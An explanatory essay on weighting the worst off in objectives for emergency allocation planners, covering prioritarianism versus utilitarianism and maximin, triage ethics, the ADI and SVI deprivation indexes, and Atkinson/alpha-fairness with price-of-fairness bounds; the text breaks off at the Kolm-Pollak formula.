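# Giving priority to the worst off in AI objectives for emergency allocation

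## Utilitarian and prioritarian rules for scarce help in emergencies

Emergency allocation means deciding who gets scarce help, such as ventilators in a pandemic, seats on evacuation buses, or drinking water after an earthquake. A planner is any system that allocates such help or recommends how to, from a point score on a hospital form to a language model. It has to compare one person's loss with another's, and philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to do this. Utilitarians give equal benefits equal weight, whoever receives them, while prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is.

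Suppose a flood has hit two districts of equal size, a lower town and an upper town, and a single medical team can reach only one of them before dark. In the lower town, the clinic is under water and many people were in poor health before the flood. A typical resident there has a wellbeing level of 20 on a scale of 100, where wellbeing means how well a person's life is going overall. Without a clinic to work from, the team would raise that level only to 26. A typical resident of the upper town is at 60, and the team would raise that to 70 because the clinic there still has power. The gain is the rise in level that the team brings, which is 6 points in the lower town and 10 in the upper town. A loss is either a fall in level or the gain a district misses when the team goes to the other one.

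| Plan | Lower town | Upper town | Total | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team goes to the lower town | 26 | 60 | 86 | 26 |
| Team goes to the upper town | 20 | 70 | 90 | 20 |

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's wellbeing under a plan into one number, so that a planner can put the plans in order. The utilitarian rule is the simplest: choose the plan with the largest total wellbeing. The team goes to the upper town, since 90 beats 86. Under maximin only the lowest level counts, and the aim is to raise it as far as possible. The team goes to the lower town, since 26 beats 20. (Leximax, which many authors call leximin, settles ties by doing the same for the next lowest level, and so on up.)

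A prioritarian chooses the plan with the largest weighted total, where a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The team therefore goes to the lower town if a point of benefit there counts for more than about 1.67 (10/6) times as much as a point in the upper town. At double weight, for example, the lower town's 6 points count as 12 and outweigh the upper town's 10, but at one and a half times they count as only 9. Now suppose the team could raise the lower town by only one point. At double weight, a prioritarian would send it to the upper town, since 10 is more than 2. A follower of maximin would still send it to the lower town, even if the upper town stood to gain 30. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe prioritarianism as a family of rules that approaches utilitarianism at one end and absolute priority for the worst off at the other.

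The points measure benefit rather than supplies. A litre of water does more for someone who has had none all day than for someone with a full tank, and a utilitarian already counts that difference. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Parfit stipulates that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit however well off the recipient is. He needs this assumption to ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. He also warns that such figures suggest a precision that wellbeing doesn't have, even in principle. Utilitarians will often favour the badly off because such people are often easier to help, but prioritarians favour them even when they are harder to help.

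### The case for priority

Parfit starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The parent can move either to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child is at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the other child is at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. Nagel nevertheless thinks it more urgent to help the child who is worse off, though he allows that other considerations could outweigh the urgency. On these numbers, a prioritarian would choose the city only if a point for the handicapped child counts more than five times as much as a point for the healthy one, which is a heavy weighting. Parfit gives no figure, and says "we must simply use our judgement" about how much benefit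 to the better off would outweigh a benefit to the worse off.

Adler and Norheim want to keep three features of utilitarianism. It judges plans by what happens to people's wellbeing, gives each plan a score, and extends easily to choices under uncertainty. Its defect, as they see it, is that a gain to someone well off justifies a loss to someone badly off whenever the gain is even slightly larger, however wide the gap between the two people. Giving more weight to gains for the worse off removes this defect and keeps those three features. In *Prioritarianism*, Adler (2017) uses the idea of claims across outcomes. Roughly, a person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for her, and the claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is. The lower town's residents stand to gain less than the upper town's, but being worse off strengthens their claims.

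Prioritarians give a benefit extra weight because of the recipient's own level, which doesn't commit them to valuing equality in itself. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Suppose a second flood drags the upper town down to 20 and does the lower town no good. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must grant that things have become better in one respect. Prioritarians escape this problem, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection, because they see the second flood only as a loss. Adler and Norheim point out that a prioritarian comparison can also ignore anyone the choice leaves unaffected. Unlike a planner that scored equality, a prioritarian planner therefore needs no information about how an unaffected third district across the valley is faring.

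Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that the priority view ignores the separateness of persons, the fact that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that the view is a plausible response to that fact. He concedes, though, that it may disregard the unity of a single life, within which a gain can make up for a loss.

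### The case for equal weights, and for maximin

The utilitarian case begins from impartiality. Everyone's interests count, and a given benefit is worth the same whoever receives it. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, connects this to rational choice. He thinks that people choosing their society's rules without knowing who they would be should maximise their expected wellbeing. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone does that by choosing the rules with the highest average wellbeing.

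Harsanyi's best-known example is a triage case. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover completely. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, and Harsanyi rejects the principle for this reason. The case is a strong objection to absolute priority for the worst off but a weak one to moderate priority. A full recovery outweighs a few more months of life unless benefits to the worse-off patient get extreme weight, so a prioritarian can also treat the first patient. Lumer (2005), in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, recommends the priority view on these grounds, as a middle way that keeps both utilitarian efficiency and concern for the worst off.

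Harsanyi has an objection that applies even to moderate priority. He asks why anyone should discount a person's legitimate needs merely because that person is healthy, or at least not desperately poor. A resident of the upper town with a crushed leg could ask a prioritarian planner the same question. To answer her, the planner would have to know how she is doing, not just that her neighbours are doing well.

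Maximin is prominent because of John Rawls, whose difference principle requires a society to arrange its institutions to the greatest benefit of its least advantaged members. He too imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but thinks they would guard against ending up at the bottom. Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, emphasizes reciprocity instead. Everyone's cooperation produces what a society distributes, and those with less can accept that others have more when the arrangement also improves their own prospects.

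Rawls applied maximin to income and social position, not to wellbeing as such, as Lumer notes. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also distinguishes it from the cautious rule of the same name for choices under uncertainty. In a passage that Harsanyi quotes, Rawls calls it "a macro not a micro principle" and denies that it tells a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi replied scathingly that the antibiotic case easily scales up to a health service choosing between hundreds of thousands of treatable patients and hundreds of thousands of hopeless ones, and that no one has said at what number of people the moral principle is supposed to change.

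A planner is hard to place on either side of this distinction. A formula that ranks every casualty in a region is more like an institution than one doctor's choice, but it allocates treatment patient by patient. Designers who adopt maximin for ventilators can take the rule from Rawls, but they will need their own argument for it.

Giving priority to the worst off also requires defining who is worst off. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) describes Winslow's attempt to derive triage from Rawls. On this account, people choosing without knowing their own position would most want to avoid death, so they would first treat those whom a modest share of resources can save. Moskop and Iserson object that the worst off are arguably the patients least likely to survive, and treating them first would result in more deaths.

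### What changes in an emergency

In an emergency, the supply of help cannot grow in time. The American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022) gives the example of organ transplants, where there would be too few hearts and livers even if every potential donor agreed to give, so some patients who could benefit must go without. Time is also short, and Moskop and Iserson warn that hesitating out of moral uncertainty is often the worst option, which is a reason to settle the weights beforehand.

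Triage officers have to guess at the benefits. Passing over the mortally wounded saves lives only if they can tell which wounds are mortal, in conditions that Moskop and Iserson describe as unfamiliar, chaotic and fast-changing. Mistakes are also permanent when someone dies waiting, whereas a tax system that leaves someone short one year can make it up the next.

Ordinary emergency care runs on "sickest first". In a well-supplied emergency department, staff treat the most urgent cases first and the rest wait, sometimes in pain and at some added risk. In a sense this gives priority to the worst off, but a utilitarian would usually do the same, since the most urgent patients tend to gain most from prompt treatment and the others mainly lose time. The two views diverge when not everyone can eventually be treated. Moskop and Iserson write that the focus may then move from the individual patient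 to the group, with the aim of saving as many lives as possible. A severely injured patient whom doctors could save may die because the same effort will save several others. In many of the hospital evacuations after Hurricane Katrina, staff had to reverse their normal order, taking out first the patients who could walk, then those who did not depend on intensive care or advanced equipment. Crisis standards of care, the official rules for rationing when demand exceeds what hospitals can supply, are meant to govern that reversal.

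Saving the most lives also differs slightly from the utilitarian rule. In *Pandemic Justice*, Rhodes distinguishes triage from maximising the years of life gained. Triage withholds scarce treatment only from the few people least likely to survive, while maximising life-years requires ranking everybody. During the American flu vaccine shortage of 2004, health departments gave high priority to elderly people and people with weak immune systems because they were the most likely to die. Rhodes argues that a planner maximising life-years would have favoured the young and healthy.

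Rhodes also accuses Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who proposed principles for rationing in the Covid-19 pandemic, of inconsistency for wanting both to maximise benefit and to give priority to the worst off. The two aims are inconsistent if each is absolute, but a weighted total pursues both at once. The charge also assumes that prioritarians compare one person's standing with another's, which Parfit denies. Emanuel had argued for mixing principles long before the pandemic. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) examined eight simple principles, including favouring the worst off and maximising benefit, and concluded that none was sufficient alone.

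Some philosophers reject adding up gains and losses across people. John Taurek imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. Each of the six would lose a life, so Taurek would give them equal chances, perhaps by tossing a coin. Frances Kamm replies, as Moskop and Iserson also report, that the world is worse if more people die, and that we should honour as many requests for rescue as we can. If the six are otherwise equally well off, utilitarians and prioritarians both save the five. Maximin gives no guidance, because somebody ends up at the lowest level either way, and leximax is needed to break the tie. Such cases are common in triage, so plain maximin is a poor objective for it, even without Harsanyi's complaint.

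### Every objective contains weights

A human dispatcher can make such choices for years without saying how much one district's suffering should count relative to another's. Software that searches for the best plan needs an objective, a quantity to maximize or minimize, which determines which plan counts as best. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) gives the example of a disaster that brings down the power grid. Managers may send repair crews to the cities first, because that reconnects more households sooner, while rural areas stay dark for a very long time. An objective that counts households reconnected per hour has no explicit term for fairness or priority, but it still gives every household equal weight, however long it has been without power and whether or not someone inside depends on an oxygen machine. If the objective were instead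 the value of property saved, a house worth three times as much would count three times as much.

Adding a fairness term doesn't by itself make the weights easier to see. Chen and Hooker discuss a model by Eisenhandler and Tzur, who multiplied total benefit by a measure of how equally it is spread. This product is equivalent to a mixture of total benefit and a measure of equality, each weighted by one half. Chen and Hooker remark that this may suit the intended use, but that one may ask why the weights should be one half. They add that a transfer among millionaires can score as highly on measures of equality as one that helps the very poor, so a planner built on these measures may give the worst off no particular priority.

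A language model that recommends where to send the medical team may have no written objective for the task, but its choices still imply a weight for benefits to the lower town. If it picks the upper town when that town would gain 10 points and the lower town 6, it counts a point of benefit in the lower town as worth less than 1.67 points in the upper. If it switches to the lower town once the gain there rises to 8 points, it counts that point as worth more than 1.25. The model's implied weight is the one that best explains a run of such choices, and it can differ from any weight its designers wrote down.

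## Deciding who is worst off and what counts as a loss

In the flood example, each town's wellbeing level was given, but a real planner has to work it out. Its designers first have to decide which facts make someone badly off and what unit to use to measure what people could lose. Two designers who both give the worst off double weight can still build planners that send the team to different patients if they make these decisions differently.

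Suppose two patients have the same infection and the same chance of dying without treatment. One is a woman of 70 who has been poor all her life. She lives on high ground, in a district whose water mains broke three days ago. The other is a well-off man of 25 whose riverside flat lost running water this morning and will probably flood again tonight.

| Meaning of "worst off" | The woman of 70 | The man of 25 | Who is worse off |
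|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest now | Same risk of death | Same risk of death | Neither |
| Fewest years lived | 70 years | 25 years | The man |
| Socially disadvantaged | Poor all her life | Well off | The woman |
| Longest deprived | Three days without water | Less than a day without water | The woman |
| Most exposed to the hazard | High ground | Riverside | The man |

### Sickest first and youngest first

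Much of organ allocation, like ordinary emergency care, follows the rule in the top row of the table, "sickest first". Persad and colleagues define this as priority for people with the worst prospects without treatment. They reject it outright because it ignores how well a patient will do after treatment and judges people at a single moment. A hospital that gives its only liver to an acutely ill patient passes over someone with slowly progressing liver disease, who may be worse off by the time her liver fails. If livers are always scarce, saving her later means denying a liver to someone else.

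Persad and colleagues prefer a modified form of "youngest first", because they think people who die young have had the least of something supremely valuable, years of life. A strict version would give most scarce help to infants. But they think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a two-month-old, because the 20-year-old has projects under way and other people have invested years in her. Their "complete lives system" gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40. The man of 25 would therefore have close to the highest priority, and the woman's poverty would not raise hers. They argue that favouring the young has an appeal that favouring the poor lacks, since everyone passes through every age.

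Public opinion about who should get priority depends heavily on the question. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, 48.5% of respondents picked sickest first as the most important principle for allocating organs, and only 2.4% picked youngest first. But when researchers ask which of two patients to save, age matters a great deal. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, cites a study in which 94% preferred saving a 5-year-old over a 70-year-old, and 80% preferred saving a 35-year-old over a 60-year-old.

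Davies objects that age is a poor guide to how good a life has been. Some people of 34 have already had better lives than some people of 70, partly because of racism, sexism, poverty and disability discrimination. How much this helps the woman of 70 depends on what is measured. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. If the man has had 25 years of full health, he has had 25 QALYs, and the woman has had fewer only if her health has averaged below about 0.36. So if only health counts, the younger person will usually be worse off. The objection is stronger if wellbeing is measured broadly, because decades of poverty then count even for someone in fair health.

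Davies allows age a limited role at the start of life, because people who die in childhood are always among the worst off. This conflicts with the complete lives system, which gives infants a lower chance of treatment than young adults.

### A whole life or the present

Youngest first is based on how a person's whole life has gone, and sickest first on their present and future health. Herlitz (2018), in *Health, priority to the worse off, and time*, uses pairs of invented patients to argue that both views matter. Sarah's health is at 0.3 until she is 40, then at 0.9 for twenty years and 0.8 for another twenty. Theresa has full health until 40, then stays at 0.3 for forty years. Over their whole lives Sarah gets 46 QALYs and Theresa 52, so Sarah is worse off. At 41, however, Sarah can expect 34 more QALYs and Theresa only 12, and Herlitz would help Theresa.

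In the other pair, Oscar and Jerry both face forty years at a health level of 0.6, but Oscar has spent his first forty years at 0.5 and Jerry has spent his in full health. A planner that considered only future health would treat them the same. Herlitz thinks Oscar should come first, and that a planner should therefore consider past health too. Both cases rely on intuition, and someone who would rather help Sarah has little reason to give up the whole-life view.

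A more radical doubt about comparing whole lives comes from Parfit's earlier work, which, according to *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*, treated a person as something like a series of successive selves. If he was right, compensating a woman of 70 for a deprived childhood resembles compensating her for what happened to somebody else.

The whole-life view has an odd consequence in short emergencies. Three days without water barely change the total well-being in a seventy-year life, so a planner that used whole-life levels would base its priority weights almost entirely on how people's lives had gone before the flood. It would still count thirst when estimating the benefit of a delivery. The view is easier to defend for allocating ventilators, where the rest of a life is at stake.

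Health economists sometimes measure the health a patient stands to lose instead. Suppose the man would have 50 healthy years left if he recovered and the woman would have 10. His absolute shortfall is 50 years and hers is 10, but their proportional shortfall is the same because each would lose all their remaining healthy years. *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs*, a case study across several diseases, found that absolute shortfall and lifetime QALYs gave similar results, while proportional shortfall concealed the size of the loss. Supporters of proportional shortfall reply that people of every age have a legitimate claim to fulfil their health potential.

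All these measures leave out the woman's poverty, except where it has damaged her health. Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom give extra weight to severe illness when they set healthcare priorities. In *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare*, Juth, Gustavsson and Sandman (2025) take severity to cover only how badly an illness affects health, on the premise that healthcare has a narrower job than making lives go well overall. That premise is harder to defend for a planner that also hands out food, shelter and transport.

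Judging people by the hazard ahead of them also requires deciding whom to compare. In *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, Żuradzki (2026) imagines a pandemic in which 33.4% of people aged 55 to 64 will catch a virus that kills 0.75% of those it infects in that age group. Among people aged 65 to 74, only 10% will catch it, but it will kill 2.5% of those. Across each whole group, the younger people are very slightly more likely to die (2,505 deaths per million against 2,500). Among the infected, the older people are much worse off. A planner handing out vaccines doesn't yet know who will be infected, so it seems right to use the risk across each whole group, but a hospital treating infected patients should use the death rate among the infected.

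### Lives, years, hours and money

The choice of unit can determine who is saved before any priority weight applies. Saving either patient saves one life, but saving the man saves five times as many life-years as saving the woman. Persad and colleagues give a harder example, in which a planner can save either one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Counting lives favours the three 70-year-olds, but counting life-years favours the 20-year-old by 60 to 30.

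QALYs weight each year of life by its quality, which may work against the worst off. Persad and colleagues report that a measure used in the British health service scored life with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of perfect health. Extending such a life by ten years therefore counts as 8.5 years, although someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value an extra year as much as anyone else. A designer would need a priority weight of about 1.18 (1/0.85) just to make that person's year count as much as a healthy person's. Disability-adjusted life-years, which the World Health Organization has endorsed, raise the same problem because they count a year with blindness as roughly 0.6 of a healthy year.

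Hours without water or electricity are easy to count and don't depend on anyone's income, but an hour doesn't do the same harm to every household. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) surveys research that asks households how outages affected them. Some influences vary by event and service, but low socioeconomic status consistently makes the effect worse. Poorer households also find it harder to prepare, since supplies cost them relatively more and shops are often further away. The tenth hour without water may also do more harm than the first, which is why some relief planners use estimates of deprivation cost instead of raw hours.

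Money is the most convenient unit for measuring losses because it puts houses, crops and power stations on one scale, but it is also the unit that most favours the rich. Suppose a flood barrier would save a tenth of the value of every house behind it. It would save $50,000 on a $500,000 house and $5,000 on a $50,000 house, so a planner that minimises damage in dollars gives the richer household ten times the weight. A family that owns almost nothing gets almost no weight, even if the flood would destroy everything it has.

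GFDRR's *Unbreakable* (2016), a World Bank policy note covering 117 countries, estimates that people in the poorest fifth lose only half as much property to disasters as the average person, but more than twice as much wellbeing. The note compares two ways of reducing the share of people exposed to natural hazards by 5%. Protecting only people in the poorest fifth would avoid $7 billion a year in property losses, while protecting only the others would avoid $19 billion. But protecting the poorest fifth would do more for wellbeing, with gains equivalent to $40 billion in consumption, compared with $22 billion from protecting the others.

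As with the litre of water, a utilitarian would make this correction too, before any extra weight for the worst off.

### How the deprivation indexes work

A planner rarely has data on how a person's life has gone, but it often has their address, so designers use indexes that rank neighbourhoods by deprivation. The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) combines 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing. Gopal Singh derived a coefficient for each measure from 1990 census data. A team at the University of Wisconsin now multiplies each measure by its coefficient, adds up the results and publishes a ranking of census block groups, which contain 600 to 3,000 people.

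Singh's coefficients are for standardised measures, which are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, shows that the Wisconsin team applied them to the raw figures instead. A median house price of $96,800 multiplied by its coefficient of −0.0688 contributes about −6,660 to the score, whereas a poverty rate of 21%, entered as 0.21, contributes 0.02. In this reconstruction, raising an area's poverty rate from 0% to 100% would change its score as much as a $1.42 fall in its median house price.

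Income and house prices together make up about 99% of the raw score. Petterson reproduced the published ranking almost perfectly from just those two measures, so the other fifteen probably have almost no effect on it. House prices alone correlate with the ranking at −0.98.

As a result, poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities look comfortable. One Medicare payment programme counts areas as highly deprived if they reach the index's 85th percentile. No block group in Washington, DC, reaches that cutoff, but 85 of the city's 532 do when the index's measures are standardised. Standardising also raises the share of block groups that reach it in California from 1.5% to 16%, and lowers the share in Kansas, where houses are cheap, from 30% to 13.2%. House prices are also an unreliable measure where most people rent, because the census figure covers only owner-occupied homes.

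The Center for Health Disparities Research, which makes the index, still defends it in *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)* as scientifically validated, citing its use in more than 2,500 papers. But as Petterson points out, measures of deprivation correlate so strongly with one another that almost any sensible index will predict poor health, so predicting health well doesn't show that the index's weights are right. A 2023 revision adjusted for small samples, but the index's correlation with house prices remained at −0.94. Designers who want all 17 measures to affect the score can use the standardised version that Rollings, Melendez and colleagues (2024) released for 2015, 2020 and 2022 in *National Neighborhood Data Archive (NaNDA)*.

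Two US federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, publish the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) for use in emergencies. They suggest using it to estimate how much food and water an area will need, or to plan evacuations for people without cars. The 2022 edition has 16 census variables in four themes: socioeconomic status, household characteristics, racial and ethnic minority status, and housing and transport. The agencies rank every census tract from 0 to 1 on each variable, add up the 16 rankings and rank the totals. Using ranks keeps dollar amounts from dominating the total, but it discards the distances between tracts, so a tract with far more poverty than the next one ranks only one place higher.

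The SVI also weights its four themes unequally. It adds up 16 variables, one for minority status and five for each of the other themes, so minority status makes up one sixteenth of the total and each other theme five sixteenths. CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* nevertheless describes the themes as equally weighted. It also encourages users to add their own weights, so a designer could correct the imbalance.

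The indexes often disagree. In *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices*, Rollings, Noppert and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of only 0.51 between the two. Of the tracts in the most vulnerable tenth on the SVI, 19.4% were in the least deprived 40% on the ADI. These tracts had a median home value of about $426,000, compared with $77,000 in tracts where the indexes agreed, but their households were more than twice as likely to be overcrowded. Rollings and colleagues had to average the ADI over larger areas than its makers recommend, which adds some error, but the pattern is what Petterson's account would predict.

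Even a well-built index of disadvantage may not predict where a disaster will do most damage. Blando (2026), in *Ranking the wrong places*, tested the European Union's vulnerability index on Italian floods. The ten provinces it ranked as most vulnerable later suffered 16% of the damage, less than the 20% expected from ten provinces chosen at random. The ten ranked highest on the national flood hazard map suffered 44%, though this may overstate how well the map predicts damage, because it was newer than the forecasts. In a second test, the index's components were best at predicting which provinces lose more from the same flooding, once Blando had reweighted them using past losses. These results show that a planner needs separate measures of exposure and disadvantage. They don't show that the index fails to find the people whose wellbeing suffers most, because both tests measured losses in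 euros (relative to provincial income in the second).

### From an area to a person

An area's score describes its residents on average, and a planner that applies it to each of them commits what statisticians call the ecological fallacy. In Petterson's data, a block group at the 85th percentile for poverty has 21% of its residents below the poverty line. If a planner doubled the weight of everyone there, nearly four in five of the people it favoured would not be poor by that measure, while poor people in richer areas would get no extra weight.

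Misjudging individuals by their area's score does less harm when the help goes to the whole area, as a water truck does, than when a hospital applies the score to one patient, a correction that designers of the Pittsburgh triage score have proposed. There is still a case for using area scores, because living in a deprived neighbourhood may itself make people worse off, whatever their income. Designers who rely on this argument should say so, because it also justifies giving extra weight to well-off residents.

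### Counting severity twice

Severity can affect both the benefit a planner predicts and the weight it gives to that benefit. Suppose one person has a 2% risk of dying from a virus, another has a 1% risk, and a vaccine would remove the risk. The vaccine would benefit the first person twice as much. If the planner also gives that person double weight for being at greater risk, their benefit counts four times as much as the second person's.

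Whether this is a mistake depends on the reason for the weight. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* separates a principle of greater benefit from a principle of helping the worse off, and counts each independently. On that view, four to one may be right. Juth and colleagues likewise describe severity as changing how much a health service will pay for a given gain in health, without changing the estimate of the gain. The planner does count twice if its designers chose the double weight because high-risk people gain more from the vaccine, since the predicted benefit already includes that. It also counts twice if doctors have already raised the benefit score for desperate cases.

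Age raises the same issue. Counting life-years already favours the man of 25 by five to one, and a youngest-first weight would favour him further. Persad and colleagues accept both considerations, but they justify the extra priority by fairness and object to treating a year of a young person's life as more valuable in itself.

Disadvantage can also reduce the predicted benefit. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* points out that marginalised groups in the United States have more chronic illness, so rules that favour the patients most likely to benefit tend to count against them. Suppose chronic illness lowers a ventilator's survival benefit from 40 percentage points to 30. A weight of 1.33 for disadvantage would only cancel that reduction, leaving the patient with no priority over a healthier one. Designers can check for both problems by changing one patient's severity while holding the other inputs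 fixed and seeing which terms in the formula change.

### What a specification must record

The right entries depend on the kind of help. These examples are for two planners, one that allocates ventilators on a whole-life view and one that sends out water trucks.

| Decision | Ventilators | Water trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off | People who would die having lived the fewest years | People who have gone longest without safe water |
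| Period that counts | Whole life | Since the supply failed |
| Comparison group | Patients who need a ventilator now | All districts without supply |
| Unit of loss | Life-years | Harm from hours without water |
| Source of the data | Each patient's records | Delivery logs for each street |
| Where severity enters | Predicted benefit only | Estimated harm, with any extra weight listed separately |

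The specification should also state which edition of each index it uses and how to handle missing data. CDC/ATSDR disclosed that the 2000 SVI, as released in October 2022, ranked incomes in reverse until a correction in January 2026. They also enter missing values as −999. A program that read −999 as a real poverty rate would treat the area as having no poverty.

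## Choosing the function that adds up gains and losses

Once a planner's designers have settled who is worse off and how to measure what people could lose, they still need a formula that turns those figures into one score. Suppose the lower and upper towns flood again, and this time the relief agency has several teams to divide between them. The towns are still equal in size, and the agency has three workable plans, which would leave a typical resident at these levels of wellbeing:

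| Plan | Lower town | Upper town | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90 | 110 | 70 |
| B | 35 | 70 | 105 | 35 |
| C | 45 | 50 | 95 | 5 |

The simplest formula is the sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where W is the score, n is the number of people and uᵢ is the wellbeing of person i. The towns are equal in size, so one typical resident can stand for each. Plan A scores highest, with 110. Switching from A to B takes 20 points from the upper town and gives the lower town 15, so B is better only if a point in the lower town counts for more than 1.33 points in the upper. Switching from B to C takes another 20 points and gives the lower town only 10, so C is better than B only if a point in the lower town counts for more than 2 in the upper.

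### The Atkinson family

Probably the best-known formula that combines total benefit with priority is a family that economists name after Atkinson and operations researchers call alpha fairness:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), for any α of 0 or more except 1

W = Σ ln uᵢ, for α = 1

Σ means "add up over everyone", and α is inequality aversion, which sets how fast the weight on a gain falls as its recipient becomes better off. The main formula would divide by zero at α = 1, so that case has its own line, which uses the natural logarithm, ln. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace this family of functions to a 1970 paper in which Atkinson turned earlier measures of risk aversion into a measure of inequality aversion.

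| α | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 + 90 = 110 | 35 + 70 = 105 | 45 + 50 = 95 | A |
| 1 | ln 20 + ln 90 = 7.50 | ln 35 + ln 70 = 7.80 | ln 45 + ln 50 = 7.72 | B |
| 2 | −(1/20 + 1/90) = −0.0611 | −(1/35 + 1/70) = −0.0429 | −(1/45 + 1/50) = −0.0422 | C |

Adding logarithms ranks plans in the same order as multiplying their levels, so B (35 × 70 = 2,450) ranks above C (45 × 50 = 2,250) and A (20 × 90 = 1,800). At α = 2 the exponent is −1, so each plan's score is minus the sum of the reciprocals of its levels. The score closest to zero is best, and C beats B by a small margin. B is best for every α from about 0.27 to about 1.73.

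The number α sets an exchange rate between one person's gains and another's losses. Chen and Hooker (2021) explain in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model* that when a worse-off person at level uᵢ gains one unit, a better-off person at uⱼ can lose (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units without changing the score. At plan A's levels of 20 and 90, a small gain to the lower town therefore counts 4.5 times as much as an equal gain to the upper town when α = 1, and about 20 times as much (4.5²) when α = 2.

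These rates hold only for small gains, because they shrink as the gap between the towns narrows. With α = 1, the rate is 4.5 at plan A, 2 at plan B and 1.1 at plan C. Moving from B to C would be justified only if the rate averaged more than 2 over the move, but it starts at 2 and falls, so a planner with α = 1 stops at B. Chen and Hooker say it is unclear which α suits a given application. Designers can at least calculate the exchange rates for typical cases and ask whether they could defend them.

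### The price of priority

The loss from giving priority to the worst off is the percentage by which a plan's total falls short of the largest achievable total. Plan B falls 5 points short of 110, a loss of about 4.5%, and plan C falls 15 points short, a loss of about 13.6%.

The percentage loss depends on what the total includes. If the towns would be at 15 and 45 without help, the teams add 50 points under plan A, 45 under B and 35 under C. Counting only the points the teams add, the loss compared with plan A is 10% for B and 30% for C. A designer who reports a small percentage loss should say which total it is based on.

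Bertsimas and colleagues study the same ratio under the name "price of fairness", and prove how large it can get for any α. They assume that the planner can blend plans smoothly and that every party would reach the same maximum if the planner favoured it alone. The price is then at most

1 − min [ (x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)·x) ]

where n is the number of parties and "min" means the smallest value of the fraction as x runs from 1 to n. For two parties this gives 8.6% at α = 1, 9.7% at α = 2 and 11.1% for maximin. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) improves on the first figure, showing that the worst possible case at α = 1 is 6.7%.

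Plan C's 13.6% is above the limit for α = 2 because that limit assumes the two towns have equal maximums. No plan takes the lower town above 45, while the upper town can reach 90. Bertsimas and colleagues have a looser bound for unequal maximums. When one maximum is twice the other, it allows a price of fairness of 25% at α = 1 and about 30% at α = 2, though it still assumes that the agency could blend its three plans. Health planners will usually need the looser bound. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that nobody can rescale QALYs person by person to make the maximums equal, because a QALY has a value of its own that allows comparison between people.

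The bounds also grow with the number of parties. With equal maximums and α = 1, the bound is 25% for four parties and 81% for a hundred. For maximin with a hundred parties, it is 96%. The worst cases arise when some people need far more of the resource than others for each point of benefit, which is common after a disaster. The general bound is therefore of little use for a planner serving hundreds of districts. Its designers can find the actual loss in total benefit by solving each problem twice, once with their chosen formula and once with the plain sum.

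Bertsimas and colleagues also measure the opposite loss, which is how far the lowest level falls below the best that any plan could achieve. Here the best is 45, so plan B leaves the lower town 22% short of it and plan A 56% short.

### Burdens, and scales without a true zero

The Atkinson family needs an absolute scale of wellbeing, one with a meaningful zero. If the designers had put the zero ten points lower, the same lives would have scored 30 and 100 under plan A, 45 and 80 under B, and 55 and 60 under C. At α = 2, plan B would now win, with −0.0347 against −0.0348 for C. Wellbeing levels must also be above zero. At α = 1 or more, a single person at exactly zero makes the score minus infinity, however well everyone else is doing. This is awkward if the unit is remaining years of life and some patients will die today.

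The Kolm-Pollak formula avoids this problem:

K = −(1/κ) · ln [ (1/n) · Σ e^(−κuᵢ) ]

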